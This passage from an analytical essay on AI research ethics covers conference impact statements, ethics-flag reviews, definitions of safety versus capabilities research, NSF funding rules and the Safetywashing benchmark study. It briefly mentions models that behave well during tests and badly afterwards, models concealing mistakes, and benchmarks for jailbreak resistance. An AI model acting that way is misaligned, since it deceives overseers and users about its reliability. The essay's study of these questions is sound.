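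Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the 2021 statements. NeurIPS had asked about negative effects, yet 36% of authors discussed positive ones, and some discussed only those. Authors warned of malicious users in 14% of the statements and wrote in 8% that theoretical work has no effect on society. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm, and 2% had acted to reduce it themselves. Authors commonly argued that a paper shares the problems of its whole subfield and adds no new ones. NeurIPS exempts generic optimisers for the same reason, but these authors also applied the argument to more specific work.

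Music research conferences provide a useful comparison because they have different rules. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) reports that when one conference offered a free extra page for ethics in 2024, 37 of its 133 papers (28%) used it. Another conference requires an ethics statement and tells authors to cover funding, conflicts of interest and consent. Of 50 AI papers there, 49 included a statement, but few went much beyond those topics.

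Requiring impact statements changes what authors write, and the wording of the requirement largely determines which topics they cover. Authors who follow the instructions exactly may still have spent only twenty minutes thinking about their paper's impact. Nobody has tested whether writing these statements makes researchers better at foreseeing harm.

### Which papers reviewers flag

Conferences can also send a paper to specialists. An ethics flag is a mark by which a technical reviewer asks for a separate ethics review. In 2020 NeurIPS had an ethics adviser and a pool of 22 ethics reviewers, according to Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). They saw only flagged papers that had strong technical reviews, and there were 13 of these. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, report that the chairs rejected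 four and accepted seven on condition that the authors rewrote the impact section or removed problematic data. (Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone until 2021. The two accounts fit together if the 2020 rule protected authors from rejection over a poor impact statement, but not over the research itself.)

In 2021 the ethics reviewers looked at every flagged paper, however weak its technical reviews. The chairs report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues) that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs conditionally accepted eight papers, all of which eventually got in, and rejected one because its authors could not have fixed the problems in time. They called the process "educational, not prohibitive", so it would be unfair to judge it by the number of rejections, but it had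 very little direct effect on what the conference published.

Reviewers flagged only 52 papers, about one submission in 175, for inappropriate potential applications or impact. The chairs later searched for keywords and found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. They also found authors still using datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

Which papers got a flag depended heavily on luck. NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees as an experiment. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees agreed about 95.58% of the papers, mainly because they both left most papers alone, and chance alone would have produced 95.03%. That gives a kappa of

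(0.9558 − 0.9503) / (1 − 0.9503) ≈ 0.11

which is far below the 0.45 that Birhane and colleagues reported for values in papers.

The specialists often disagreed as well. Among papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw a problem in 39% of cases, neither did in 35%, and they split over the remaining 26%, as calculated from the percentages that Bengio and colleagues give. Some of the mistaken flags came from reviewers who disliked a paper, for instance because it presented its results badly.

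Ethics reviewers usually ask authors to add text. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from that year. In 67% of them the reviewer recommended adding material to the paper, in 6% removing something, and in 27% taking steps to reduce harm. One reviewer called a paper a "very 'upstream' methodological contribution" whose uses were hard to foresee, but still wanted the authors to discuss possible applications. Authors who replied always accepted at least some of the advice, but the reviews of 215 rejected papers were not public, and their authors may have been less willing to accept advice.

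### Following flagged papers to the next conference

Authors have a strong reason to agree with reviewers who can still change their scores. What they do after a rejection, when they revise the paper and submit it elsewhere, is a harder test of that agreement. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) followed papers through that process. They used ICLR because it is the only one of the three main conferences that publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers.

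They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. Flags have become much more common, rising from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. ICLR rejected 1,857 of the flagged papers, or their authors withdrew them. Authors often change a paper's title and co-authors between submissions, so Nishi and colleagues searched a database of publications for similar titles, names and abstracts, and then read each likely pair. They confirmed 446 resubmissions. For each one they found the reviewer's concern, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and recorded what had changed:

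| Change related to the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 83% of cases, authors did not change the methods or procedures that had worried the reviewer. In the other 17%, they made changes such as removing identifying details, getting approval from an ethics board or adding a safety test. "Methods" here covers data, models, tests and experimental design, and "procedures" includes consent, oversight and data access.

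Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions, some of which were missing from the next version. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern, while the others discussed technical problems. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6 and the others gave it a 4 or a 5, so the authors had more to gain from satisfying the lower-scoring reviewers.

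An author who ignores a flag and submits the paper elsewhere is also unlikely to be flagged again. At NeurIPS in 2021, one committee flagged 23 papers, and the other flagged three of those. If committees elsewhere are as inconsistent, the chance of a second flag is about one in eight.

To learn why authors behave this way, Nishi and colleagues requested interviews about all 25 papers, and three authors agreed. One described the new version as "mostly similar", with another table and more metrics. Another compared review to a "coin flip", and had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results largely unchanged. The third accepted some criticisms as fair, but saw review as "really about an editorial process". This author's team had cut the disputed material, rewritten the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation.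 Recruiting that many people is a substantial change, so authors' comments about review may understate its effect on their work. The interviews suggest possible explanations, but three are too few to show how common each one is.

Some of the authors in the 83% had nothing to fix. At NeurIPS in 2021, both specialists saw no problem in about 35% of flagged papers with two ethics reviews. If the same were true of the 446 ICLR papers, about 156 would have needed no change, and the 76 authors or teams who changed their methods or procedures would make up 26% of the remaining 290, compared with 17% of all 446.

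For other papers, the reviewer may have wanted only a change of wording, such as an added discussion of misuse. If changes of wording count, authors acted on the flag in 229 of the 446 cases, or 51%. Nishi and colleagues reasonably exclude such changes because they want to know whether review affects research, but their result doesn't mean that 83% of authors defied their reviewers. The result also depends on which changes were judged to be "mainly" wording. The four researchers who coded the papers met regularly to compare their decisions, but they don't report how often they agreed.

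The study may also have missed the largest effects of flags. The 446 papers are only 24% of those that ICLR rejected or authors withdrew. Some of the other 1,411 may never have reappeared because a flag persuaded the authors to drop the project, as Nishi and colleagues acknowledge. If x projects ended for that reason, the share of authors who changed course would be

(76 + x) / (446 + x)

This reaches a half when x is 294, or about a fifth of the missing papers. That seems high, given how little weight authors appear to give flags, but it is consistent with the data.

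The estimate could also be too high, because authors revise rejected papers for many reasons and the study has no comparison group of papers without flags. If 10% of similar papers would have gained a safety test or lost some identifying details anyway, the flags would account for only 7 of the 17 percentage points. The study therefore shows that visible changes to flagged research are uncommon among papers that reappear, but not how many of those changes the flags caused.

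Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors privately tell the next conference about earlier flags and how they responded. This would at least remove the advantage of resubmitting a paper until a committee misses the concern. But a mistaken flag could follow a paper from one conference to another. To reduce that risk, they would have an independent ethics reviewer reassess the concern, without telling the technical reviewers about the earlier review.

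They don't report results for methods papers separately, and the changes they describe mostly concern experiments, releases and people's data. An author whose paper contains only a theorem and standard test data has few procedures to change, so an ethics flag would probably change only the paper's wording, if anything.

### Boilerplate, speculation and politics

Some researchers think conferences shouldn't ask about social impact at all. Prunkl and colleagues see promise in the NeurIPS requirement but also set out many of the objections. One objection, which Roger Grosse also raised with Joseph Redmon, is that predicting social effects takes expertise. Nobody expects ethicists to assess whether a computer could efficiently calculate their idea of fairness, and computer scientists may be no better at assessing effects on democracy. A shallow statement might even do harm if readers assume that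 somebody has looked into the risks.

Organisers reply that people learn by trying. NAACL, a conference on language processing, described the aims of its 2021 ethics review as in the first instance "pedagogical", meaning that it wanted to teach authors and reviewers. Someone who spends an afternoon on the question and asks a colleague in another department may plausibly learn something, but someone who copies two sentences from a website is much less likely to.

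Hecht and colleagues expected some authors to use stock phrases, and thought even these would be better than silence. That was reasonable when almost nobody mentioned harm. But when any author may copy the same text, readers can't tell whether a paper's risks are ordinary or its authors never thought about them. The text is mainly useful as a record, because ICML warns authors that the statement will be visible if somebody later flags the paper. Anyone who used the stock wording for a method of tracking people would then have to defend that choice. ICML's ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs can.

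Another worry is that reviewers will mark down papers whose politics they dislike. Hecht and colleagues answer that authors and reviewers need only agree on a list of effects, and can disagree about whether those effects are good. This works for an impact statement, but to reject a paper somebody has to decide whether the harm is bad enough. In 2015 a computer networking conference considered a study of internet censorship that had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without asking them, to test which websites they could reach. The committee had no shared rule that could settle the matter, and after long debate it published the paper with a note at the top about the ethical controversy.

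Employers may have more influence on these statements than reviewers do. Prunkl and colleagues point out that companies have reasons to play down risks that could cost them money or lead to lawsuits. Barnett and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in 25 prominent papers on generating music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen included an ethics statement, and only two of those discussed copyright. At the music conference with the optional page, 13 of the 29 statements that dealt with possible harms discussed it. The numbers are small and the two groups of papers differ in other ways, but copyright is an obvious issue for a company that trains a model on other people's songs.

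A public record of impact statements can be useful even if many are poor. Ashurst and colleagues compared 1,898 statements and could see which risks authors already recognised and which they neglected. A checklist makes such comparisons harder, because authors can scatter the discussion through the paper or skip it. Barnett and colleagues also complain that a long, tedious checklist leads researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy.

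### Reviewing a project before it starts

By the time researchers submit a paper to a conference, they have usually chosen the problem, collected the data and run most of the experiments. They can still revise the text easily, but replacing a dataset may take months. Many people who want ethics review to affect research therefore want it to happen earlier, as it does at the institutional review boards that universities use to protect participants in experiments. Those boards mostly consider harm to the participants, though, not what others will later do with the results.

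Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is meant to address a broad range of harms early in a project. Researchers who win a grant from one of the university's AI programmes can't receive the money until they have completed the review. They describe the project's risks to society and how they will address them, and a panel from several disciplines responds. In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who set up the review, reported on its first year.

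| Review | Harms it considers | When it happens | What researchers risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional review board | Harm to participants | Before the study | Permission to do the study |
| NeurIPS and ICML | Harm to participants and to society | After most of the work | Publication, though only in rare cases |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Harm to society | Before the money arrives | The grant |

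The panel considered 41 proposals that year. The problems it raised most often included harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data and dual use. In a survey, 58% of researchers said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all of them were willing to go through it again.

This 58% is not directly comparable to the 17% of flagged ICLR papers whose authors changed their methods or procedures, because the two figures measure different things. The Stanford researchers reported their own impressions of a process run by colleagues, while Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in the papers themselves. The Stanford panel also read every proposal and had further exchanges with some of the teams, including 10 of the 35 that had applied for seed grants, whereas a flag at ICLR often came from one reviewer out of four. A fair comparison would require following the Stanford projects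 to publication and checking what the researchers had done differently, preferably alongside similar projects that had no review.

Asking researchers to consider impacts early isn't enough by itself. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment in which a funder asked nanoscience researchers to list the possible environmental, health and social risks of their projects in their grant applications. Very few addressed the environment, and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who did better had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Stanford's panel supplies such specialists, which may matter as much as its timing.

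Ethics specialists are also scarce. Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences could require a short ethics submission before the full paper. In 2025 NeurIPS had 641 ethics reviewers and 21,575 submissions, so two early reviews of each submission would have meant about 67 papers per reviewer, compared with four or five in 2021. A conference would therefore have to select the projects that most need attention, such as those that involve personal data or identify people.

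A new method for person re-identification would be a clear candidate for ethics review at the planning stage, when its developers could still decide whose pictures to use, whether to ask those people's permission, and whether to build in limits on searching. A panel would have much less to discuss with someone planning a general optimiser, though it could ask which tasks the researcher meant to speed up and whether the method would work on a small budget. The biggest question would be whether the world needs cheaper training at all, and a panel that judges one project at a time is poorly placed to answer it.

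## Defining safety research and capabilities research

Some AI researchers think AI systems may become dangerous as they become more powerful. They want safety research, which is meant to prevent harm, to advance faster than capabilities research, which makes systems able to do more or to do the same with fewer resources. Typical capabilities research might produce an optimiser that halves the computation needed for training, while typical safety research might produce a method that makes a medical program flag an X-ray for human review when it looks unlike anything in the program's training data.

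Anyone who separates safety research from capabilities research rejects purpose-neutrality, because they judge whether general methods are good to advance before anybody has proposed an application. But people who draw this distinction often still assess a technique without asking who will run it, as believers in neutrality do. They talk as if the technique were safe or dangerous in itself, and a researcher could tell which by studying the algorithm. Researchers who have chosen a "safety" topic can then feel as free to ignore the uses of their work as someone who designs an optimiser and calls it neutral.

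The label also affects money and influence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the borders of a field shape what its researchers read, whom they work with and which experts politicians listen to. There are at least five ways to define the two kinds of research, and they classify important cases differently.

### By the researcher's aim

Harding and Kirk-Giannini count a project as AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Such harm includes bias and loss of privacy as well as disasters. They reject a narrower definition that limits the field to catastrophic risks from future systems, and another that limits it to the methods of safety engineering, which would leave out philosophical work and proposals for regulation. Their definition does exclude some ethical research, such as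 work on who has a legitimate claim to power over AI, or on how AI could help people flourish.

If safety research is defined by its aim, it includes a company training the most powerful model in the world because it sincerely believes that a careful developer should get there before a careless one. Few projects would do more for capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, consider this argument for racing ahead and call it "highly dubious" that anyone could reliably keep such a lead. The definition also excludes work that it arguably should include. Someone who studies the inner workings of neural networks out of curiosity, rather than to prevent harm, might discover why models give false answers.

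Harding and Kirk-Giannini could accept both verdicts, because they are defining a field, and a field can contain harmful work. Bloodletting was part of medicine even though it killed patients. But then a funder couldn't tell from the label whether a piece of work is good to advance. Conference reviewers would also struggle to apply the label, because they don't see authors' names and can't count on a stated aim. Two teams could submit the same theorem, one hoping to prevent accidents and the other to sell more software.

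### By the property improved

Safety research and capabilities research can be defined by what a technique improves, which a reviewer can see without knowing the researcher's motives. On this definition, safety research improves properties such as robustness (coping with attacks and unusual situations) or honesty, and capabilities research improves properties such as accuracy and reasoning. The definition suits machine learning because researchers can measure many of these properties with benchmarks.

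Truthfulness is a difficult case. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. One team trains it on more facts, and it then gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Another team trains the original model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. It declines 25 questions, 20 of which it would have got wrong, leaving 65 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Both teams reduced the number of false answers, but only the first made the model more knowledgeable.

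Hendrycks and Mazeika deal with this by splitting truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (being right about as often as one's confidence implies) and honesty. They advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty, since accuracy is plainly a general capability. This makes the definition workable for truthfulness, but some properties can't be split this way. For example, the same skill at planning ahead helps a system achieve more difficult goals and avoid steps that it could never undo.

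### By the kind of evidence

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) distinguishes mainstream AI research from alignment research by what each has to show. Alignment is the part of safety concerned with keeping the goals and behaviour of very capable systems compatible with human values. Mainstream research reports average performance and demonstrates that systems have certain abilities, which a researcher can usually do by showing that a system does something. Alignment research has to show that a system will not behave hazardously, even in conditions nobody has tried, and put a limit on the worst outcomes.

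Some arithmetic shows how different the two tasks are. To measure an accuracy of about 90% to within one percentage point takes roughly 3,500 independent tests. Now suppose that a system passes n independent tests without a single failure. The highest failure rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. It therefore takes about 3,000 clean tests to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, and three million to rule out one in a million. Commercial aviation sets a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. To confirm that by flying alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 300,000 years for one aircraft, so engineers also have to reason from the design. Navaie offers the aviation figure only as an analogy, because alignment researchers lack the accident records and well-defined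 types of failure that would give such a number meaning. A model might also behave well during tests and badly afterwards, in which case a clean record proves much less.

This standard is a good account of what a claim of safety requires, but a poor definition of safety research. Theorists routinely prove how long a sorting algorithm will take on the worst possible input, and nobody thinks this protects the public. Much work that people call alignment research fails the standard. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited an independent check of its main claim, such as a replication or an outside audit. The sample is very small and only one person coded it, but a single alignment paper that fails the standard is enough to refute it as a definition. Navaie presents the standard as a norm that alignment research ought to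 meet, which makes more sense.

### By the net effect on risk

If the point of safety research is to make people safer, it seems natural to define it by whether it does. Safety research would be whatever lowers the total risk from AI, and capabilities research would be whatever makes systems more powerful without lowering it. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to demonstrate a reduction in total risk, and they borrow a rough equation from safety engineering:

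Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Managers of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard from a leak by using less dangerous chemicals, the exposure by building far from towns, and the vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact, but taking them literally shows how a safety technique could backfire. Suppose a technique halves the chance that a model makes a serious mistake each time someone uses it, and companies then trust the model enough to use it three times as often. If nothing else changes, the risk is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times what it was.

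Defining research by its net effect handles this case well, but it includes work that nobody would call safety research. Suppose a company spends a year on a larger model that never works, and the delay gives regulators time to prepare. The failed project lowered the risk, so by this definition it was safety research. A funder would also have to rely on a paper's expected effect, because nobody knows its net effect when it comes out. Two funders could agree on everything a technique does and still classify it differently, if one thought faster progress was dangerous and the other thought it would save lives.

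### By differential progress

Hendrycks and Mazeika's own proposal is easier to measure. They note that researchers who raise a safety score often raise general capabilities too, and call this side effect a capabilities externality. Their examples of general capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning about typical problems. They don't consider these good or bad in themselves, because a more intelligent system may avoid more mistakes but also do more damage. They advise researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, so that systems become safer than they would have by default. Differential progress means advancing safety faster than the capabilities that create the risk.

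One way to put this into numbers is to plot the safety scores of existing models against their capability scores and fit a line with slope β. If a technique adds ΔC points of capability and ΔS points of safety, its excess over the trend is

excess = ΔS − β · ΔC

Suppose that safety scores normally rise 0.8 points for each point of capability. Technique P adds 10 points of capability and 8 of safety, exactly what the trend predicts, so its excess is 0. Technique Q adds no capability and 6 points of safety, so its excess is 6. The verdicts change if the usual slope turns out to be 0.5:

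| Technique | Capability gain | Safety gain | Excess if the slope is 0.8 | Excess if the slope is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Q | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| R | 10 | 12 | 4 | 7 |

At the lower slope, P becomes modest differential progress and R's excess overtakes Q's, although the techniques have not changed. Only Q's excess stays the same, because the trend does not affect the excess of a technique that has no effect on capability. This is a practical argument for the stricter advice that Hendrycks and Mazeika give to more cautious researchers, to avoid capabilities externalities altogether.

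The verdict also depends on which tests people choose. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest comparing a safety score, such as how well a model detects unusual inputs, with a rough measure of general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy or an Atari game score. If P added only 2 points on a different safety test and the slope was still 0.8, its excess would be −6. Q's zero is also open to doubt, because a technique could leave ImageNet accuracy unchanged and still make a system better at planning.

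The formula gives absurd results when used alone. A technique that removed 10 points of capability and left the safety score unchanged would have an excess of 8 at the higher slope, so it would rank above Q. Hendrycks and Mazeika avoid this by requiring researchers to first show that the safety score rose. P is a more serious counterexample. It makes a model 8 points safer, which would benefit the patients of a hospital that was going to use the model anyway. Yet at the higher slope, it gets no credit as safety research.

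Hendrycks and Mazeika would reply that P's 8 points would have come anyway. Plenty of people already work on general capabilities, so safety researchers can leave that work to others and use the results later. But then P's 10 points of capability would have come anyway too, so P deserves less blame as well as less credit. The argument is a better reason to work on Q than to regard P as dangerous.

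### Vague or incoherent?

All five definitions have counterexamples, but that does not make the distinction useless. A vague distinction, like the one between tall and short people, has clear cases on each side and doubtful ones in between, and people use such distinctions without much trouble. A distinction must be abandoned if it is incoherent, meaning that nothing could satisfy it, like the idea of a largest whole number.

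Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, argued in 2024 that "alignment" and "capabilities" describe AI systems better than they describe research. We can ask what a model can do and whether its goals are the ones people want. Research is harder to sort, partly because important discoveries have effects in unexpected places. For example, physicists studying the motion of the planets found laws that also apply to falling objects on Earth. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how difficult alignment will be.

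These are good reasons to distrust confident labels, but unpredictable effects don't make a distinction vague, let alone incoherent. A tumour will either spread or not, even though doctors may be unable to tell which. Disagreement about how difficult alignment will be is also partly about facts. Ngo's argument better supports the charge of vagueness when a project has several effects that nobody knows how to weigh against each other.

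Ngo also observed that most machine learning research belongs in neither category, because it improves performance on a narrow task and probably won't generalise far. For example, a better method for person re-identification does little to advance AI in general, so someone worried only about general capabilities could ignore it even though it could do harm. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, work to limit the method's harm to privacy would be safety research, but the method itself would still fit neither category. Classifying research as safety or capabilities therefore can't replace asking what a method is for.

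Ngo kept the two terms but proposed using them for the ends of a spectrum, which is a sensible way to treat a vague distinction. Research is closer to the alignment end if it deals with a model's worst behaviour rather than its average behaviour, and if it tries to understand what happens inside the model rather than just improve its performance. He expected most scientific work on optimisers to mainly help people design better optimisers, and to reveal less about the models those optimisers produce. By that standard, even a rigorous proof about an optimiser would usually be closer to the capabilities end.

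### Whether safety is a property of models

In 2024 Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, objected more radically that the safety of any technical advance, including one in safety or alignment, depends on the society that receives it. An AI system that reliably does what its user wants is safer in one sense, but the user may want help building a dangerous system. Companies also use such advances to release products sooner. Critch added that faster progress is not always more dangerous, since a late breakthrough could have a great deal of spare computing power to exploit. He concluded that researchers have to think about who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them.

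A program that finds flaws in software, for example, produces a list that a hospital can use to repair its systems or a thief can use to break into them. Testing the list can't determine whether it was safe to produce, because that depends on who asked for it. Navaie likewise holds that safety depends on how people develop, test and deploy technical systems, and isn't a property of the systems alone. Hendrycks and Mazeika also treat safety as a property of a whole system of people and machines, which includes competition between companies and managers' attitudes to risk. By their account, then, a gain on a safety benchmark measures only part of what they care about.

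However, some facts about models matter in almost any setting. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and a café has good reason to prefer tougher ones. Similarly, a model that conceals its mistakes from all its users has a defect, whoever they are. Ngo's point that alignment describes AI systems makes most sense for tendencies like this one. But a tendency isn't the same as safety, since a model that conceals nothing from its user can still help the user rob a hospital.

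A defender of safety research can also accept Critch's examples and say that the work helps in expectation. Suppose that a technique for making models obedient has a 20% chance of being used mainly by people who will abuse it, in which case it raises the risk of a disaster by 10 units. Otherwise it lowers the risk by 5 units. The expected change is

0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 10 = −2

so the technique is worth having, although it is not safe in every setting. If the chance of abuse were 40%, the expected change would be +1, and it would be better not to publish. The break-even point is one in three.

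Critch's argument therefore supports the charge of incoherence, but only against the idea that a technique can be safe in itself. It doesn't refute the claim that a technique will probably reduce harm, given who is likely to use it. But the 20% is a fact about society that nobody can find by studying the algorithm. Anyone who defends safety research this way has to give up the assumption that its moral character can be judged from the technique alone.

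### Bridges that don't fall down

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, has doubts about treating safety as a separate subject. In his slides for a talk, *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017), he asked whether the field could change how it defines itself. He noted that a civil engineer says "I design bridges" without adding that the bridges don't fall down. Staying up is part of what makes a bridge design competent. The title of a podcast episode with Russell, *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI* (2023), makes the same point.

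Russell's diagnosis is also relevant to purpose-neutral research. He pointed out that AI researchers, like economists and statisticians, work out how to pursue a goal and leave it to somebody else to supply the right one. He thought this was dangerous, because a system that is very good at pursuing a slightly wrong goal can do a lot of damage. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he imagined a household robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and cooks the cat. Most families would consider this a bad robot, rather than a capable one with a safety problem. Russell's alternative is to make safety part of the basic method, by building machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave.

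Engineers draw a similar distinction between safety and capacity, so the comparison with bridges does not make the distinction between safety and capability meaningless. Suppose that a bridge carries loads of up to 100 tonnes and that its cables would break at 300, which gives a safety factor of 3. A new steel is 25% stronger, so cables of the same thickness would break at 375 tonnes. The owner can keep the old limit and raise the safety factor to 3.75, or raise the limit to 125 tonnes and keep the factor at 3. An engineer can say exactly how much of the improvement went into safety and how much into capacity. But the owner makes that choice, not the inventor of the steel, and many researchers who publish general methods are in the inventor's position.

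The comparison also fits malfunctions better than harms the buyer intends. A bridge that collapses fails by its owner's standards as well as everyone else's, and so does a robot that cooks the cat. But a tracking system that finds a protester for the secret police does what its buyer paid for. Making safety part of competent design would prevent malfunctions but not this kind of harm, unless competence included refusing some customers.

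Russell objects to a division of labour in which most researchers make systems more powerful and a few others try to make them safe. His argument doesn't support the charge that the distinction between safety and capabilities research is vague or incoherent, since saying that good engineers build safe bridges requires being able to tell safe bridges from unsafe ones. As long as the field divides its work this way, there is a case for naming the neglected part.

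### A rule for funding safety research

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried to turn the distinction between safety and capabilities research into a rule with its call for proposals *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which offered $20 million over two years. Federal News Network described the programme as applying lessons from bridges and airplanes to software. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with risks from advanced AI, recommended a $5 million grant towards the programme.

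NSF's call excluded proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on standard measures such as accuracy. Applicants had to explain in plain English what they meant by safety, list the conditions under which their guarantees would hold, and plan rigorous tests. NSF therefore combined two of the definitions by asking which property a project would improve and what kind of evidence it would produce. It also asked how the project would bring about the improvement.

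The rule resembles differential progress, but it doesn't penalise capabilities externalities. At a slope of 0.8, P's whole gain in safety is a downstream effect of capability, so P doesn't qualify, while Q clearly does. R is harder to place. The trend accounts for 8 of its 12 points of safety, so a strict reviewer would call its gain "primarily" downstream and reject it. At a slope of 0.5, the trend accounts for only 5 of the 12, and R would qualify despite adding 10 points of capability. "Primarily" is vague, but reviewers can apply it to most proposals without trouble, much as judges can apply "reasonable".

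The call also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, although Hendrycks and Mazeika count robustness to adversaries as a main branch of safety research. NSF may have wanted to leave security to its other programmes. But anyone who defined safety research by the programme's scope would have misclassified a large body of work for administrative reasons.

NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. A team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison planned to design algorithms that detect data unlike what a system normally receives, and a team at Princeton planned a supervisor that monitors a robot or self-driving car and intervenes when necessary. Both projects clearly fit the rule. The list omits rejected proposals, so it is not evidence of how often the exclusion made a difference.

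One of the winning projects is a borderline case. Researchers at the University of Virginia proposed to test self-driving car software in rare but realistic situations that might make it fail, and then to improve the software to prevent those failures. A car that stops crashing in such situations is both safer and better at driving. The project fits the rule because it starts from the failures. A proposal to raise the software's average driving score would probably have been out of scope, even if it had prevented just as many crashes.

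## Three tests of the line between safety and capabilities

A reviewer applying a rule like NSF's has to know which safety gains come from better general performance. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find this out for common safety benchmarks. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting a capability gain as safety progress. The study, whose co-authors include Hendrycks and Mazeika, empirically tests their idea of differential progress.

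### One score for capability

Ren and colleagues began with 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles, and collected the results of 26 chat models. They rescaled each test so that the models' average was 0 and their spread was the same. A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so a single weighted sum captures most of the differences between models:

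capability = w_1·z_1 + w_2·z_2 + … + w_12·z_12

Here z_1 is a model's rescaled result on the first test and w_1 is that test's weight. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the weights that spread the models out as much as possible. The resulting score accounts for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which developers have not yet tuned for conversation. A tiny model from the Qwen family scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

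Next they ranked the chat models on each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer, and compared this ranking with the one for capability. If there are n models and a model's two ranks are d places apart, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place between the two rankings, so the sum of squared differences, Σd², is 4 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

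For comparison, maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 0.815. The capability tests have an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.4 as low.

| Benchmark | What counts as a good result | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.888 |
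| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.787 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.285 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −0.314 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving well in text adventure games | −0.499 |
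| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

About half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. Comparing scores with training compute gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.831 for TruthfulQA. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise the higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety. The weapons result is negative almost by design, because the test counts knowledge as unsafe. The sycophancy result is more interesting, because nobody designed that test to penalise capable models.

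Two benchmarks with the same stated aim can fall on opposite sides of the line. ANLI and GCG both test resistance to adversaries. ANLI is a set of questions written to fool earlier language models, and its correlation with capability is 0.815. GCG is an attack that adds a computed string of characters to a harmful request, and its correlation is −0.284.

The way researchers calculate a score can matter as much as what they test. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between the probability a model states and what happens, counted as 1 or 0. Suppose that model A always says it is 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, while model B always says 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores (where lower is better) differ:

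A: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

B: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

Model B scores worse only because it answers fewer questions correctly. Across chat models, accuracy has a correlation of 0.955 with the Brier score, but 0.201 with a measure that uses only the gap between confidence and accuracy.

The high correlations are more certain than the low ones. With 26 models, an observed correlation of 0.285 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, and the real uncertainty is larger because many models belong to the same families.

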